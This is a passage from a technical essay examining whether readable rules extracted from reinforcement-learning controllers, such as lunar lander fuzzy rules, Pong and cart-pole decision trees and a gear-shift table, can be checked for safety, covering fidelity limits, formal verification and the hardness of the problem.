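The explanation understates what the rule does. At −0.37, the main engine is completely off, and at 0.02 the side engines are off too, so the tilted craft is in free fall. A reader who takes the minus sign literally might make the opposite mistake and think the engine thrusts downward. Araballi and colleagues give downward thrust at low altitude as another example of a rule an auditor would flag, but this main engine can't run in reverse.

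Gravity won't realign the craft either. It pulls equally on every part, so in free fall a craft that isn't rotating keeps its tilt. The side engines directly change its rotation, according to the description of the lander in *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* (2026). Rule 10 is labelled an attitude correction, but it leaves those engines off. Cutting the main engine does have one benefit, because the engine pushes a tilted craft sideways.

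Suppose the simulator gives a height of 0.3 and a vertical velocity of −0.4. If we apply Gymnasium's conversion factors and treat the simulator's unit of length as a metre, the craft is 2 metres up and falling at 3 metres per second. If Rule 10 alone controls it, the impact speed is the square root of 3² + 2 × 10 × 2, or 7 metres per second, and the craft hits the ground after 0.4 seconds. The plan in *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* is for a touchdown at 0.8. Full power would stop the craft in about 0.6 metres, since the tilt reduces the engine's upward push by only 2%.

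The rule also covers a tilt in only one direction, and sources disagree about which. *InterPReT* (2026), a study of how laypeople can train a computer agent through instructions and demonstrations, uses the lander as a worked example in its language-model prompt, where a positive tilt means leaning left. DI-engine describes a positive tilt as leaning right. The code agrees with *InterPReT*, since the main engine pushes the craft left when the tilt is positive. None of the printed rules deals specifically with a craft leaning right.

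#### Rule 14: no sideways correction

Rule 14's side thrust of −0.08 is far too weak to fire either side engine, and its sign is for a push to the left, although the rule is described as making a small correction to the right. The words "gentle upward thrust" are accurate, since the main engine at 60% power slightly more than balances gravity.

The drift that the rule leaves uncorrected isn't especially slow. A horizontal velocity of −0.36 is 1.8 metres per second, and the craft is 1.3 metres left of the pad's centre. The pad extends 2 metres to each side, so without a correction the craft would cross its edge in about 0.4 seconds. The simulator allows landings outside the pad, so this is more a failure of the explanation than a safety problem.

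### The numbers that are missing

Some of these faults might disappear if the rules were printed in full. Each rule has a centre and a spread for each of eight variables, but Rule 3 is printed with only three centres and Rule 10 with one. Araballi and colleagues may have left out the rest for brevity. If Rule 3 applies only when the craft is moving quickly to the right, a push to the left is ordinary braking, though the direction given in the explanation would still be wrong.

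Whether Rule 10 is dangerous depends on its missing conditions for height and speed. Suppose its centre for height is 1.0. With a spread of 0.5, the rule doesn't fire below a height of 0.25. With a spread of 0.7, it still fires weakly at ground level, where other rules may outweigh it, so a reviewer would need to know those rules too. Perhaps Araballi and colleagues left out the conditions with centres near zero, but that would put Rule 10 close to the height of the pad, where turning the engine off is most dangerous. They can't have done this consistently, because Rule 14 includes a position that they label as zero.

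The explanation of Rule 14 places it in the "final approach", although the printed rule gives no height. Araballi and colleagues may have taken this detail from the full rule. A reviewer with only the printed version would have to accept it without being able to check it.

The actions are also incomplete, because a single number replaces each linear formula. That number could be the formula's value at the centre of the rule or its constant term, which is the value when every state variable is zero. For Rule 3, that state would be a craft at the pad, far from where the rule applies. Suppose the full formula for side thrust were −1.74 + 0.75 × height. At a height of 3.04 it would give 0.54, a push to the right, and the explanation would be correct. A reader who checked the explanation against the constant alone would wrongly reject it.

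Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) report both formulas and signs more openly in *Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry*. Their 27 fuzzy rules estimate how far a drone should turn to face a vehicle in its camera image. They state that each consequent is a weighted sum of three measurements plus a constant, which makes 108 coefficients in all. They also checked the direction of the estimated turns by computer. In about 90% of test images, the turn was towards the side where the vehicle appeared. Turns of 3 degrees or less counted as no turn, so some mismatches may be trivial. A similar check on the lander's recorded states would show how often Rule 3 really pushes right.

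The units of the conditions are also uncertain. Developers often rescale measurements before using K-means so that variables with large ranges don't dominate the clusters. If Araballi and colleagues printed rescaled centres, a height of 3.04 might be ordinary, and the calculations above for Rule 14's drift would not apply. The engine commands would stay the same unless the actions were rescaled too. The sample state's height of 1.5 would be 10 metres above the pad in the simulator's own units, yet Araballi and colleagues describe the dominant rule there as "hovering near target".

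Rule 3 may instead accurately describe a network that flies badly. Araballi and colleagues trained their network for only 50,000 steps with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* gives PPO a million steps on the lunar lander. After 50,000 steps, a network may well still fly up and out of the side of the screen, and rules fitted to its behaviour would then include climbing and pushing towards the edge. If so, a reviewer who questioned Rule 3 would have found a real fault in the network. However, a reviewer cannot tell from the printed rule whether the cause is bad flying, a poor fit or a misleading constant.

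Reading these rules was worthwhile, but it mostly caught errors in the explanations. The conflicting signs and the wrong FRAD were visible in the paper. The other findings depended on engine thresholds, units and the direction of a push, which an experienced spacecraft engineer wouldn't know without looking them up for this simulator. Araballi and colleagues knew the rules well enough to explain each one, and an AAAI symposium accepted their paper with the contradictory directions still in it. This is only one case, but it makes me doubt that experts would immediately flag a bad rule.

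None of the four rules is a proven safety violation. Proving a violation would take a counterexample, a state in which the complete program turns the engine off while the craft is low and falling fast. Finding one requires the missing centres, spreads and formulas for all 16 rules. For now, the claim that the rules have no such issues is unsupported, and Rule 10 is a good reason to ask for the missing information.

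## When is it enough to check each rule's action against its condition?

If Araballi and colleagues published all 544 numbers in their lander rules, a reviewer could check Rule 10 properly. But checking the 16 rules one at a time would still not prove that the program never shuts off the engine when the lander is low and fast. For other rule sets, the same kind of check does prove that a requirement is met. Whether it does depends on the form of the rules and on the requirement.

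### Where inspection amounts to a proof

Rule-by-rule inspection is conclusive under four conditions:

- The requirement is a state-action property.
- The rules are crisp (each applies fully or not at all), and exactly one applies in every state.
- Each consequent is a fixed action.
- The printout gives every condition in full, with its numbers.

If exactly one rule applies in each state, the program's action there is that rule's action, so every violation comes from a single rule. For each rule, the reviewer checks whether its condition overlaps the states that the requirement covers and, if so, whether the requirement allows its action. If every rule passes, the program has no violations, even in states that no test flight entered.

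Take the invented craft again, with the requirement that thrust must be at least 0.7 below 20 metres when the craft is falling faster than 10 metres per second. Suppose a decision tree gives these rules:

| Rule | Height | Downward speed | Thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 30 m | up to 8 m/s | 0.4 |
| B | up to 30 m | above 8 m/s | 0.9 |
| C | above 30 m | up to 15 m/s | 0.1 |
| D | above 30 m | above 15 m/s | 0.6 |

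Only Rule B applies in low and fast states, and its thrust is high enough, so the tree meets the requirement. If the boundary between A and B were at 12 metres per second instead of 8, Rule A would also apply at a height of 15 metres and a speed of 11 metres per second, where its thrust of 0.4 is too little. A reader might still summarise Rule A as "low and slow, brake gently". A reviewer can find the counterexample quickly by comparing the numbers, but not by reading only that summary.

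The work of checking rules this way grows in proportion to their number, so a computer can do it even for large trees. Bastani and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their 769-node Pong tree to find how far a given state can shift before the tree chooses a different action. For each leaf with a different action, their program computes the distance to the nearest state that leads there, then takes the shortest of these distances. This took under three seconds per state. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds to run the same check on a network for four states, and had not finished after an hour for a fifth.

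### Blended rules

Fuzzy rules don't meet the second condition, because several can apply at once. For example, a robot driving towards a post might have one rule that steers 30 degrees left if the post is ahead or to the right, and another that steers 30 degrees right if the post is ahead or to the left. Either rule alone would take the robot around the post. But when the post is straight ahead, both rules apply with weight 0.5, so the program steers 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 30 = 0 degrees and the robot drives into the post.

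The robot can also fail to clear the post when the rules have unequal weights. If it needs to turn by at least 20 degrees, the stronger rule must have at least five-sixths of the total weight. With a split of 80 to 20, the robot turns by only 18 degrees.

Blending does no harm when the allowed actions form one unbroken range. If every rule that fires prescribes a thrust of at least 0.7, their average is also at least 0.7. But the actions that avoid the post form two separate ranges, one on each side, so the average can fall between them. The same can happen with the lander's side engines, which are off for values around zero.

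Even with an unbroken range, the reviewer has to consider every rule that fires in the low and fast states, however weakly. For Gaussian rules, that means the whole set, including those that let the craft descend with little thrust. Some of these will fall below 0.7, and the reviewer then has to calculate whether their weights are small enough not to matter.

### Sloping consequents

A linear consequent violates the third condition. Suppose a rule prescribes a main thrust of 0.3 at its centre, and the thrust rises by 0.8 for each unit increase in some state variable. Half a unit below the centre, the thrust is 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.1. On the lunar lander, a thrust of 0.3 runs the engine at 65% power and −0.1 leaves it off, so the rule can leave the engine off even though its printed action fires it.

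Slopes too small to look alarming individually can have the same effect together. If there are eight variables, each with a slope of 0.1, and the state is half a unit off-centre in the unfavourable direction on all eight, the thrust falls by 8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, again to −0.1.

A linear formula always takes its lowest value over a box-shaped region at one of the corners. For a triangular rule, the region is the box within 1.5 spreads of the centre, so the lowest value is

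value at the centre − Σ |slope| × 1.5 × spread

with one term for each variable. The rule fires only faintly near a corner of its box, but if no other rule fires there, it sets the thrust alone, as DESCEND did in the earlier example. Gaussian rules have no box, and their formulas can give any value at all in a state far enough from the recorded ones.

### Gaps between the rules

Every state reaches some leaf of a decision tree, but triangular rules can leave states that no rule covers. Araballi and colleagues use a score called fuzzy set coverage (FSC) to look for gaps. For each variable, the score takes the highest membership that any rule gives to the variable's current value. It then averages these maxima over the d variables and over the test states:

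FSC = average over test states s of (1/d) Σₖ maxᵢ μᵢ,ₖ(sₖ)

Here μᵢ,ₖ is rule i's membership function for variable k. A score of 1 is supposed to mean full coverage. The triangular rules for the lander scored 0.933 and the Gaussian rules scored 0.974. Araballi and colleagues concluded that the surrogates don't rely on "unsafe extrapolation".

The score can't support that conclusion, because the best rule for one variable may not be the best rule for another. Suppose the invented craft has two rules. TOUCHDOWN is centred at 10 metres and 3 metres per second, and FREEFALL at 80 metres and 20 metres per second. Each extends 30 metres and 6 metres per second to either side of its centre. The craft is at 10 metres, falling at 20 metres per second.

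| | TOUCHDOWN | FREEFALL | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of height | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Membership of speed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Firing strength (product) | 0 | 0 | |

The coverage score for this state is 1.0, but neither rule fires, so the action is 0/0. Each rule is sensible on its own, so a reviewer checking them one by one would find nothing wrong. But neither applies when the craft is low and fast, which is the state the safety requirement is about. A programmer might add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but the thrust would then be 0, which shuts the engine off.

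Averaging also hides gaps. A state scores 0.875 if seven of its eight variables have perfect coverage and no rule covers the current value of the eighth. The average could therefore be 0.933 even if no rule fired in half of the test states.

The real share is probably much lower, since the surrogate's flights stayed close to the network's, but the triangles are narrow for a rule with so many conditions. Suppose the states in a cluster follow independent bell curves in six variables. About 87% of them lie within 1.5 standard deviations of the centre on any one variable, but only 42% do so on all six. The cluster's rule wouldn't fire for the other 58%, which would depend on neighbouring rules. A more useful score would record the highest firing strength in each state and report the lowest of these values as well as their average.

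A reviewer who has all the numbers can still inspect triangular rules one by one, using a cautious test. For each rule whose box overlaps the low and fast states, the reviewer finds the formula's lowest value in the overlap. If every such value is at least 0.7, and at least one rule fires in every low and fast state, the program meets the requirement. A rule set that fails this test may still be safe, because the weights may favour the stronger thrusts. Araballi and colleagues suggest that an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, could verify their rules, but they didn't try it.

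### One rule leads to the next

Even when rules are crisp and their actions fixed, a reviewer can miss violations in a moving system, because each action stays in force until the controller's next decision. Suppose the controller of the craft in the first table decides once per second. At 31 metres, with the craft falling at 14 metres per second, Rule C sets the thrust to 0.1. A second later the craft is at 17 metres or lower, and it has spent at least the last fifth of that second low and fast with almost no thrust. The craft violated the requirement between decisions, even though the rules passed inspection. To allow for this, the reviewer would have to extend the low and fast region by the distance the craft can cover in a second.

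*Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina et al., 2023) gives a similar example of a drone that has to stay inside a corridor. The drone can leave the corridor and return between two decision times, so checking only at those times would miss the violation.

The rules for balancing a pole on a cart show how much a reader can check when the tree is very small. The cart moves left if the pole leans left by more than 0.014 radians or is rotating left faster than 0.201 radians per second, and moves right otherwise. A careful reader might object that if the pole leans slightly left but is rotating quickly to the right, say at 2 radians per second, the cart would move left and speed up the rotation.

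This objection is a false alarm because the state can never arise from the starting states Schilling and colleagues chose. They proved that, from those states, the pole never leans more than 0.06 radians to the right. By their equations, a pole rotating that fast would pass 0.06 whatever the cart did. A reader can't work this out from the rules, which don't include the cart's equations of motion.

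The proof covers only the pole's angle, but reading the tree also raises the question of whether the cart stays on its track. The tree never tests the cart's position, so nothing in it keeps the cart from rolling off the end.

#### The Pong tree that could lose

Bastani and colleagues' simplified Pong is the clearest published case of readable rules with a fault in the closed loop. A ball bounces without friction in a box 30 units wide and 20 high. At the bottom is a paddle 8 units wide, which the controller can move left, move right or keep still. The state has five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The controller loses if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle.

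The network achieved the maximum score of 250 time steps in 50 test games. The tree that VIPER extracted from it, with 31 nodes and 16 rules, also played perfectly. Each rule has a crisp condition and a fixed action, but whether the policy ever loses depends on the whole sequence of states and actions in a game.

Because the game is endless, Bastani and colleagues tested this property by asking whether a ball that starts in the top half of the box always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies after each return, so the controller never loses. They chose 40 steps because a trip down and back up covers at most 2 × 20 units, and they assumed the ball's vertical speed is at least 1 unit per step.

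They then described the game to Z3, an SMT solver. The tree's conditions and the walls divide the possible states into pieces. Within each piece the paddle's action is fixed and the ball moves in a straight line or bounces in a known way, so the next state is a linear function of the current one. With a separate set of variables for the state at each step, the requirement becomes:

(the ball starts in the top half) AND (steps 1 to 40 follow the rules of motion) ⇒ (the ball is in the top half at step 1 OR step 2 OR … OR step 40)

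Z3 checked the negation of this statement by searching for a start in the top half and 40 legal steps in which the ball never gets back. If no values satisfy these conditions, the controller can't lose. Any values Z3 finds describe a lost game step by step.

Z3 found that the tree can lose a game when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle can oscillate and miss it. Each rule in this tree has a single action, so the oscillation involves at least two rules and isn't visible in any one of them. A reader would have to follow sequences of rules. Over 40 steps, 16 rules allow up to 16⁴⁰ sequences, or about 10⁴⁸, although most of these could never happen.

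Reading became useful once the solver had found a counterexample. Bastani and colleagues examined it by hand and found a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action. They added one node at the top of the tree to pick a safer action in that region. Making the paddle one unit longer also solved the problem. They reran Z3 for each repair, and it proved in less than five seconds that the controller never loses.

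The proof holds for the game as they described it, including the minimum vertical speed. Within those limits, it covers every starting position and games of any length, which no number of test games could do.

### How hard the general problem is

Schilling and colleagues also studied the problem of deciding whether every run of a system controlled by a decision tree reaches a goal without first entering a forbidden region. They proved that with no time limit the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every tree. With a limit on the number of steps, they proved that it is PSPACE-complete. It is then among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

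Complicated physics is not the cause. The result holds even if the action is simply the amount added to the state at each step. The proof for unlimited time turns a computer program into a decision tree. The program has two counters and a few kinds of instruction, and the state records both counters and the current line number:

| Line of the program | Rules in the tree |
|---|---|
| 3: add 1 to counter A | IF line = 3 THEN add 1 to A and 1 to line |
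| 4: if A is zero, go to line 7 | IF line = 4 and A = 0 THEN add 3 to line |
| | IF line = 4 and A > 0 THEN add 1 to line |

The stop instruction sets the line number to 0, which is the goal. Programs of this kind can carry out any computation, given a suitable encoding. A general method for determining whether such a tree reaches its goal could therefore determine whether any program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

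These rules are crisp, don't overlap, have fixed actions and give their conditions in full. Anyone can understand each of them, and a state-action property would be easy to check. But their combined behaviour over time can still be as hard to predict as that of any computer program, so no checklist for reading rules can settle every trajectory property.

This describes the worst case. Real controllers store numbers with limited precision and run for a limited time, so the result with a step limit is more relevant. Many practical trees are also far from the worst case. Schilling and colleagues verified five of them on a laptop. Their tool took 6.5 minutes to trace the reachable states of one, a 177-node tree for a drone. For a network controlling the same drone, earlier researchers had to split the starting states into 16 groups, each taking between 10 and 59 minutes.

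The number of rules was a poor guide to the difficulty. A nine-node tree for Mountain Car took 7 seconds on average, while a nine-node tree for swinging up a two-part pendulum took 113. According to Schilling and colleagues, the difficulty depends most on how often the set of reachable states straddles a boundary between rules, because the tool then has to split the set and follow each part separately. A reader also can't tell from the printout how often this will happen.

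### What recent verifiers find in small trees

Bastani and colleagues also proved that a three-node tree keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, but only for the first ten steps and with simplified equations. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) checked new VIPER trees for a similar task over 200 steps. Its verifier starts with a box containing all the starting states and cuts it wherever a rule boundary passes through. It moves each piece forward using the action of the rule that applies there, encloses the result in a new box, and repeats. The boxes cover every reachable state but can be slightly too large, so a "safe" verdict is a proof, while an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm.

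None of the 21 trees passed. To rule out false alarms, König and colleagues also simulated 100 million starting states, and with 20 of the trees the pole fell too far or the cart left its track. The trees were limited to between 2 and 128 leaves, with three trees at each limit, so at least two of the three smallest failed in simulation. A reader could overlook very little in a controller with only two rules.

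Some failures are extremely rare. One tree with a nearly perfect score failed from only 12 of the 100 million starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about one chance in 8,000 of including such a failure. This tree also passed the ten-step check, as did the five other high-scoring trees that König and colleagues examined.

König and colleagues then automated the kind of repair Bastani and colleagues did by hand. Their method retrains the tree from states that lead to the verifier's counterexamples, then verifies it again. For Mountain Car, where the requirement was to reach the goal within 200 steps, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that covered every permitted starting position, compared with 46 when the same procedure ran without the counterexamples. On the harder task of balancing the pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93, but no tree was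 proved safe for all 200, and the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs.

### Readable but not verifiable, and the reverse

How a network was trained can also determine whether anyone can verify the controllers extracted from it, even if they are equally easy to read. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) trained one network to keep a pendulum above the horizontal and another to keep it both above the horizontal and moving. They distilled 50 linear controllers from each network. Each controller needs only two numbers, one to multiply the angle and one to multiply the angular velocity.

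An existing verification tool proved 35 of the 50 controllers safe when the reward covered safety alone, and none of the 50 when the reward also covered movement. The tool may fail to find a proof that exists, so the second result doesn't show that all 50 were unsafe. Each controller is just two numbers, which is about as readable as a controller can get, but someone reading those numbers could not have told the 35 from the rest.

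Conversely, a controller can be verifiable without being readable. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) verifies policies that combine many trees, using a reasoning tool built for such combinations. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts a network into a tree that chooses exactly the same action in every state. Verifying the tree instead of the network was up to 21 times faster for Mountain Car and twice as fast for the pole on a cart. However, each branching point tests a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights taken from the network, so the tree helps the verifier much more than it would help a human reader.

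## Does a clean rule set say anything about the network behind it?

Chang and colleagues' trees choose the same action as the network in every state, so a proof about the tree is also a proof about the network. Most extracted rules only approximate the network. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong with them and the network still controls the system, the value of the review depends on the states in which the rules and the network choose different actions.

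### What fidelity guarantees

Suppose the rules and the network choose the same action in a share F of the tested states. In those states, a state-action property holds for both or fails for both. Any difference must lie in the remaining 1 − F, so

|network's violation rate − rules' violation rate| ≤ 1 − F

If the rules never break the requirement, the network may still break it in up to 1 − F of the tested states, and the rules will show none of these violations. The figures that Araballi and colleagues report for the lunar lander give the following limits:

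| Surrogate | Fidelity | States out of 1,000 in which the network acts differently |
|---|---|---|
| 4 fuzzy rules | 97.83% | 22 |
| 8 fuzzy rules | 95.83% | 42 |
| 16 fuzzy rules | 81.48% | 185 |
| Decision tree with 16 leaves | 60.14% | 399 |

The printed rules described as free of safety issues come from the set of 16. Even if all 16 were safe, the network could still act unsafely in 18.5% of the tested states.

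The real limit may be looser, because thrust is continuous and Araballi and colleagues don't state how close two thrusts must be to count as a match. The 16 rules have a root mean squared error of about 0.07. If the rules give a main thrust of 0.03 and the network gives −0.04, they differ by only 0.07, but the rules run the engine at half power while the network keeps it off.

An auditor could also reject a network for a fault that only the extracted rules have. If the 16 rules broke a requirement in 5% of the tested states, the network might break it in 23.5% of them or in none. Bastani and colleagues note that the original network didn't have the losing start that the solver found for the Pong tree, though they couldn't rule out other faults in the network.

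### Why 16 rules did worse than four

Sixteen rules can do anything that four can, because replacing each of the four with four identical rules leaves the weighted average unchanged. The drop in fidelity from four rules to 16 must therefore come from the way the procedure fits them.

Araballi and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the network's strategy has only a few modes and that 16 rules split these arbitrarily or fit noise. Noise probably explains little, since the 16 formulas for each thruster have 144 coefficients in total and are fitted to 4,000 states. Gaps between the triangular rules aren't the main cause either, because the Gaussian rules have no gaps and scored 81.38%.

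The penalty on steep slopes may also be a cause. The fit weights each state by the rule's firing strength, which is the product of eight memberships. If a typical membership is 0.5, that weight is about 0.004. With 16 rules, each cluster has about 250 training states, so their weights add up to about 1, and a fixed penalty of 0.1 can flatten the formula. For a single variable with a spread of 0.1, the fitted slope would be about 9% of the true one. With four rules, the clusters are larger and wider. For 1,000 states and a spread of 0.3, the slope would be about 78% of the true one. These spreads are invented, but refitting the rules with a smaller penalty would show whether the penalty is the cause.

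Araballi and colleagues recommend four to eight rules for checks before deployment and 16 or more for detailed debugging. But their 16 rules differ from the network more than eight times as often as the four do, so much of the extra detail may come from the fitting process rather than the network. A reviewer could check the tree's rules conclusively one at a time, but this would not show what the network does in 40% of the tested states.

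### Rare dangers disappear in the average

Fidelity counts every tested state equally, and *ReShap* still defined it that way in November 2026. If dangerous states make up a share h of the tested states, the fidelity within them could be as low as

1 − (1 − F) / h

or zero if this is negative. When 10% of the states are dangerous, the four lander rules must match the network in at least 78% of those. When 2% are dangerous, the four rules might match it in none of them. The 16 rules guarantee nothing about any danger that makes up less than 18.5% of the states.

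Dangerous states are probably rare in the lander's data. Araballi and colleagues report that their network earned more than 200 points, the usual mark for a successful landing, so its recordings should contain few states that are low and fast. States missing from the recordings don't affect the fidelity score. The network's landing score also makes it less likely that Rule 3 accurately describes a network that flies badly.

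Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduce the imbalance by grouping the recorded states into clusters and sampling each cluster equally often, so regions the network visits often count no more than those it rarely visits. They still sample close to states the network has visited, because sampling the whole space becomes impractical as the number of variables grows.

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) argue in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* that a copy should be most faithful where the choice of action matters most, which is in line with how VIPER weights states. In their example of a trading program, a few large price movements determine the profit, and at most other moments it makes little difference whether the program buys. On a pendulum task with 100 possible actions, giving more weight to the moments when the choice mattered most produced better and more consistent copies than plain imitation.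 On Mountain Car, plain imitation was enough.

They also derive a limit on how much reward the copy can lose. One term in it is the square of the largest difference between the two policies in any state, multiplied by γ / (2(1 − γ)³), where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. For γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 495,000, while the total weighted reward can't exceed 100 if each step earns at most 1. The limit is therefore useful only if the policies' action probabilities differ by less than about 0.014 in every state, which high average agreement doesn't guarantee.

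A single mismatch between the rules and the network can determine whether a trajectory property holds, because it changes every later state. In Bastani and colleagues' corridor example, with a time limit of 300 steps, a policy with 99.7% fidelity earns no reward, while one with 0.3% fidelity earns nearly the maximum.

### Similar rules from different networks

Liu's finding that networks with similar rules can agree no more often than chance comes from two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part pendulum. For each task, Liu trained eight networks independently with the same settings. Liu divided every state variable into four ranges, the same for all networks, which gives 256 possible conditions for the pole. A condition became a rule if the network took one action there at least eight times and in at least 70% of cases.

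Liu warns against averaging the six properties of auditability into one score:

| Property | What Liu measured | What a good result doesn't establish | Result for the pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | whether the log is unaltered and replays exactly | why the network acted as it did | passed |
| Lossless coding | whether a compressed log restores the original | an explanation of the policy | passed |
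| Rule coverage | share of new steps to which a rule applies | that the policy is correct | 48% on average |
| Behavioural agreement | share of new states in which two networks act alike | that they share a common strategy | 51.4% |
| Composition quality | performance of a controller that combines all eight rule sets | that it settles conflicts between rules in the best way | 206 steps, against 500 for the best networks |
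| Value-model reliability | whether estimates of future reward hold up on new data | that combining policies by these estimates works | failed |

None of the six is a measure of safety. The coverage result is the most relevant to how well a rule set describes its own network. A network's rules covered 48% of steps and matched its action in 89% of those, so they correctly described only about 42% of what the network did.

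The 51.4% agreement comes from a single pair of different networks for the pole. Their rule sets had an overlap of 0.58, which is the number of rules in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap between pairs was 0.56. The two sets shared 77 conditions and gave the same action for all of them. Liu then ran both networks on 10,000 new states, half from each network's own runs, and they chose the same action in 5,138. Guessing the more common action in each half would have been right in 5,132.

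In 5,000 states from the second network's runs, the first network chose one action 4,994 times, while the second split its choices almost evenly. In states from the first network's runs, the pattern was reversed. Liu suggests that four ranges per variable may be too coarse to capture these differences, since two networks can share a rule for a range and still act differently in most states within it.

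One network in the pair was also among the best, and the other was the worst. In 100 test runs, the first kept the pole up for the full 500 steps every time, and the second for 131 steps on average. This gap makes their disagreement less surprising, but it also means that a reviewer can't use the 77 rules they share to tell a controller that always succeeds from one that usually drops the pole early.

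Liu's study covers only two toy tasks and measured agreement for only one pair. On the pendulum task, the rule sets' average overlap was only 0.096 to begin with. Liu also took the rules from training logs, which include actions the networks tried while still learning. Relabelling the pendulum logs with the finished networks' preferred actions cut the combined controller's average time from 443 steps to 142. Rules with finer ranges, fitted to finished networks, might track behaviour better. The result still shows that measuring overlap between rule sets can't replace testing behaviour.

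### Running the rules instead of the network

Developers can avoid any mismatch between the rules and the network by running the rules instead, so that the reviewer reads the program that controls the system. The rules may perform worse than the network.

Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, did this for the gear-shifting logic of a car. Their network chooses a gear based on vehicle speed, engine speed and accelerator pedal position. With only three variables, they could sample the whole state space evenly, at 100 values per variable, instead of relying on states from test drives. They fitted a decision tree three levels deep and turned it into a table. The tree's two thresholds for vehicle speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal give the table 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries.

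| Controller | Miles per gallon | Speed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Table with 30 entries | 40.88 | 0 |
| Existing shift logic | 38.76 | 8 |

A speed fault occurs when the car strays too far from the test's prescribed speed, and the test allows up to ten faults. The table is more fuel-efficient than the existing logic, but keeps only 27% of the network's improvement. Laflamme and colleagues also picked a favourable example, the smallest tree that beat the existing logic. On other driving cycles, trees of this size generally had lower fuel economy and less consistent results. Trees converged on the networks' performance at a depth of about nine, so adding rules did improve the copy in this case.

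The table has a flaw that is visible on reading: at high vehicle and engine speeds with light pressure on the pedal, it gives fifth gear, while all the neighbouring entries for that vehicle speed and pedal range give eighth. On the test drive, the table shifted down to fifth at a point where the network and the existing logic stayed in eighth. Laflamme and colleagues say that engineers could spot the entry, change it to eighth and check that this helps. The same downshift appears in their plot of the drive, so it isn't clear that anyone found the flaw by reading the table alone. The case is still encouraging, because a table of 30 fixed actions over three familiar variables is about as easy to audit as a controller can be.

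A single table entry doesn't show how often the car will change gear. At an engine speed of 3,000 rpm with light pressure on the pedal, the table gives third gear at 39 km/h and eighth at 40 km/h. The network and the table both shift much more often than the existing logic because the reward left out comfort and wear. Laflamme and colleagues have so far tested the table only in simulation.

Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, went further and ran extracted rules on a live indoor 5G network with 14 phones. One controller divides radio capacity among types of service, using three formulas, and earned 78% of the original network's reward. Another decides when a phone should switch to a neighbouring cell, and earned 87%. The second has four rules, applied in order:

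- IF the new cell's signal is better by more than 0.12 AND its load is below 0.47 THEN switch
- IF the current signal is below 0.32 AND the new signal is above 0.58 THEN switch
- IF service degradation is above 0.50 AND the new signal is above 0.63 AND the new load is below 0.42 THEN switch
- OTHERWISE stay

A reviewer can easily see that the second rule ignores the new cell's load, so a phone with a poor signal may move to a crowded cell. But these four rules aren't the whole controller. Small neural networks compute "signal", "load" and "degradation" from the raw measurements, so a load of 0.47 isn't simply 47% of capacity. When Lu and colleagues fitted rules to the raw measurements instead, the controller earned only 54% of the original network's reward, so making the whole decision readable loses far more reward than the headline figure of 13%.

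The controller also has a shield, which can override the rules. Another small neural network estimates the risk of each action, and if the risk is too high, the shield substitutes an action that worked in a similar situation before. Without the shield, the slowest 1% of delays started at 265 milliseconds, compared with 172 for the original network and 135 for the full controller. Lu and colleagues attribute the long delays to phones switching back and forth between cells under extreme load. This fault shows up only over several decisions, like the oscillating paddle in the Pong game.

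The controller that divides capacity depends even more on its shield. Under the formulas alone, connections missed their speed targets 17.6% of the time, compared with 7.4% under the original network and 3.6% under the formulas with the shield. These are service failures, not accidents, but they show that readable formulas can break requirements more often than the network they replace.

The lander's rules could also run without their network, but Araballi and colleagues don't report how much reward the rules earn or how often they land the craft. The researchers plot only one flight-path comparison, which covers 50 time steps, or about one second of flight.

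## Can people follow readable rules, and do they notice unsafe ones?

If extracted rules control the system, the value of an audit depends on how well auditors can predict the action the rules will produce in a given state and judge whether it is safe. Simulatability is how well a person can make that prediction by hand. Someone who can predict the action may still be unable to judge its safety.

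A rule for the lunar lander shows the difference. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a small decision tree that was trained directly rather than extracted from a network. If the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the rate of rotation is above 0, one rule sets the main thrust to 2.1 × tilt + 0.2 and the side thrust to 9.8 × tilt − 0.5.

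Suppose the craft leans 11 degrees to the right, a tilt of −0.2. Anyone with a calculator can work out that the main thrust is −0.22, so the main engine is off. The rule has no condition on height or vertical speed, so this can happen when the craft is low and falling fast. However, a positive rate of rotation means the craft is already turning upright, and the side thrust of −2.46 runs a side engine at full power to turn it faster. If the rule still applies when the tilt reaches about 5 degrees, it restarts the main engine. Whether that is soon enough depends on the craft's height, its speed and the engine's strength, none of which are in the rule.

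### Predicting what a policy will do

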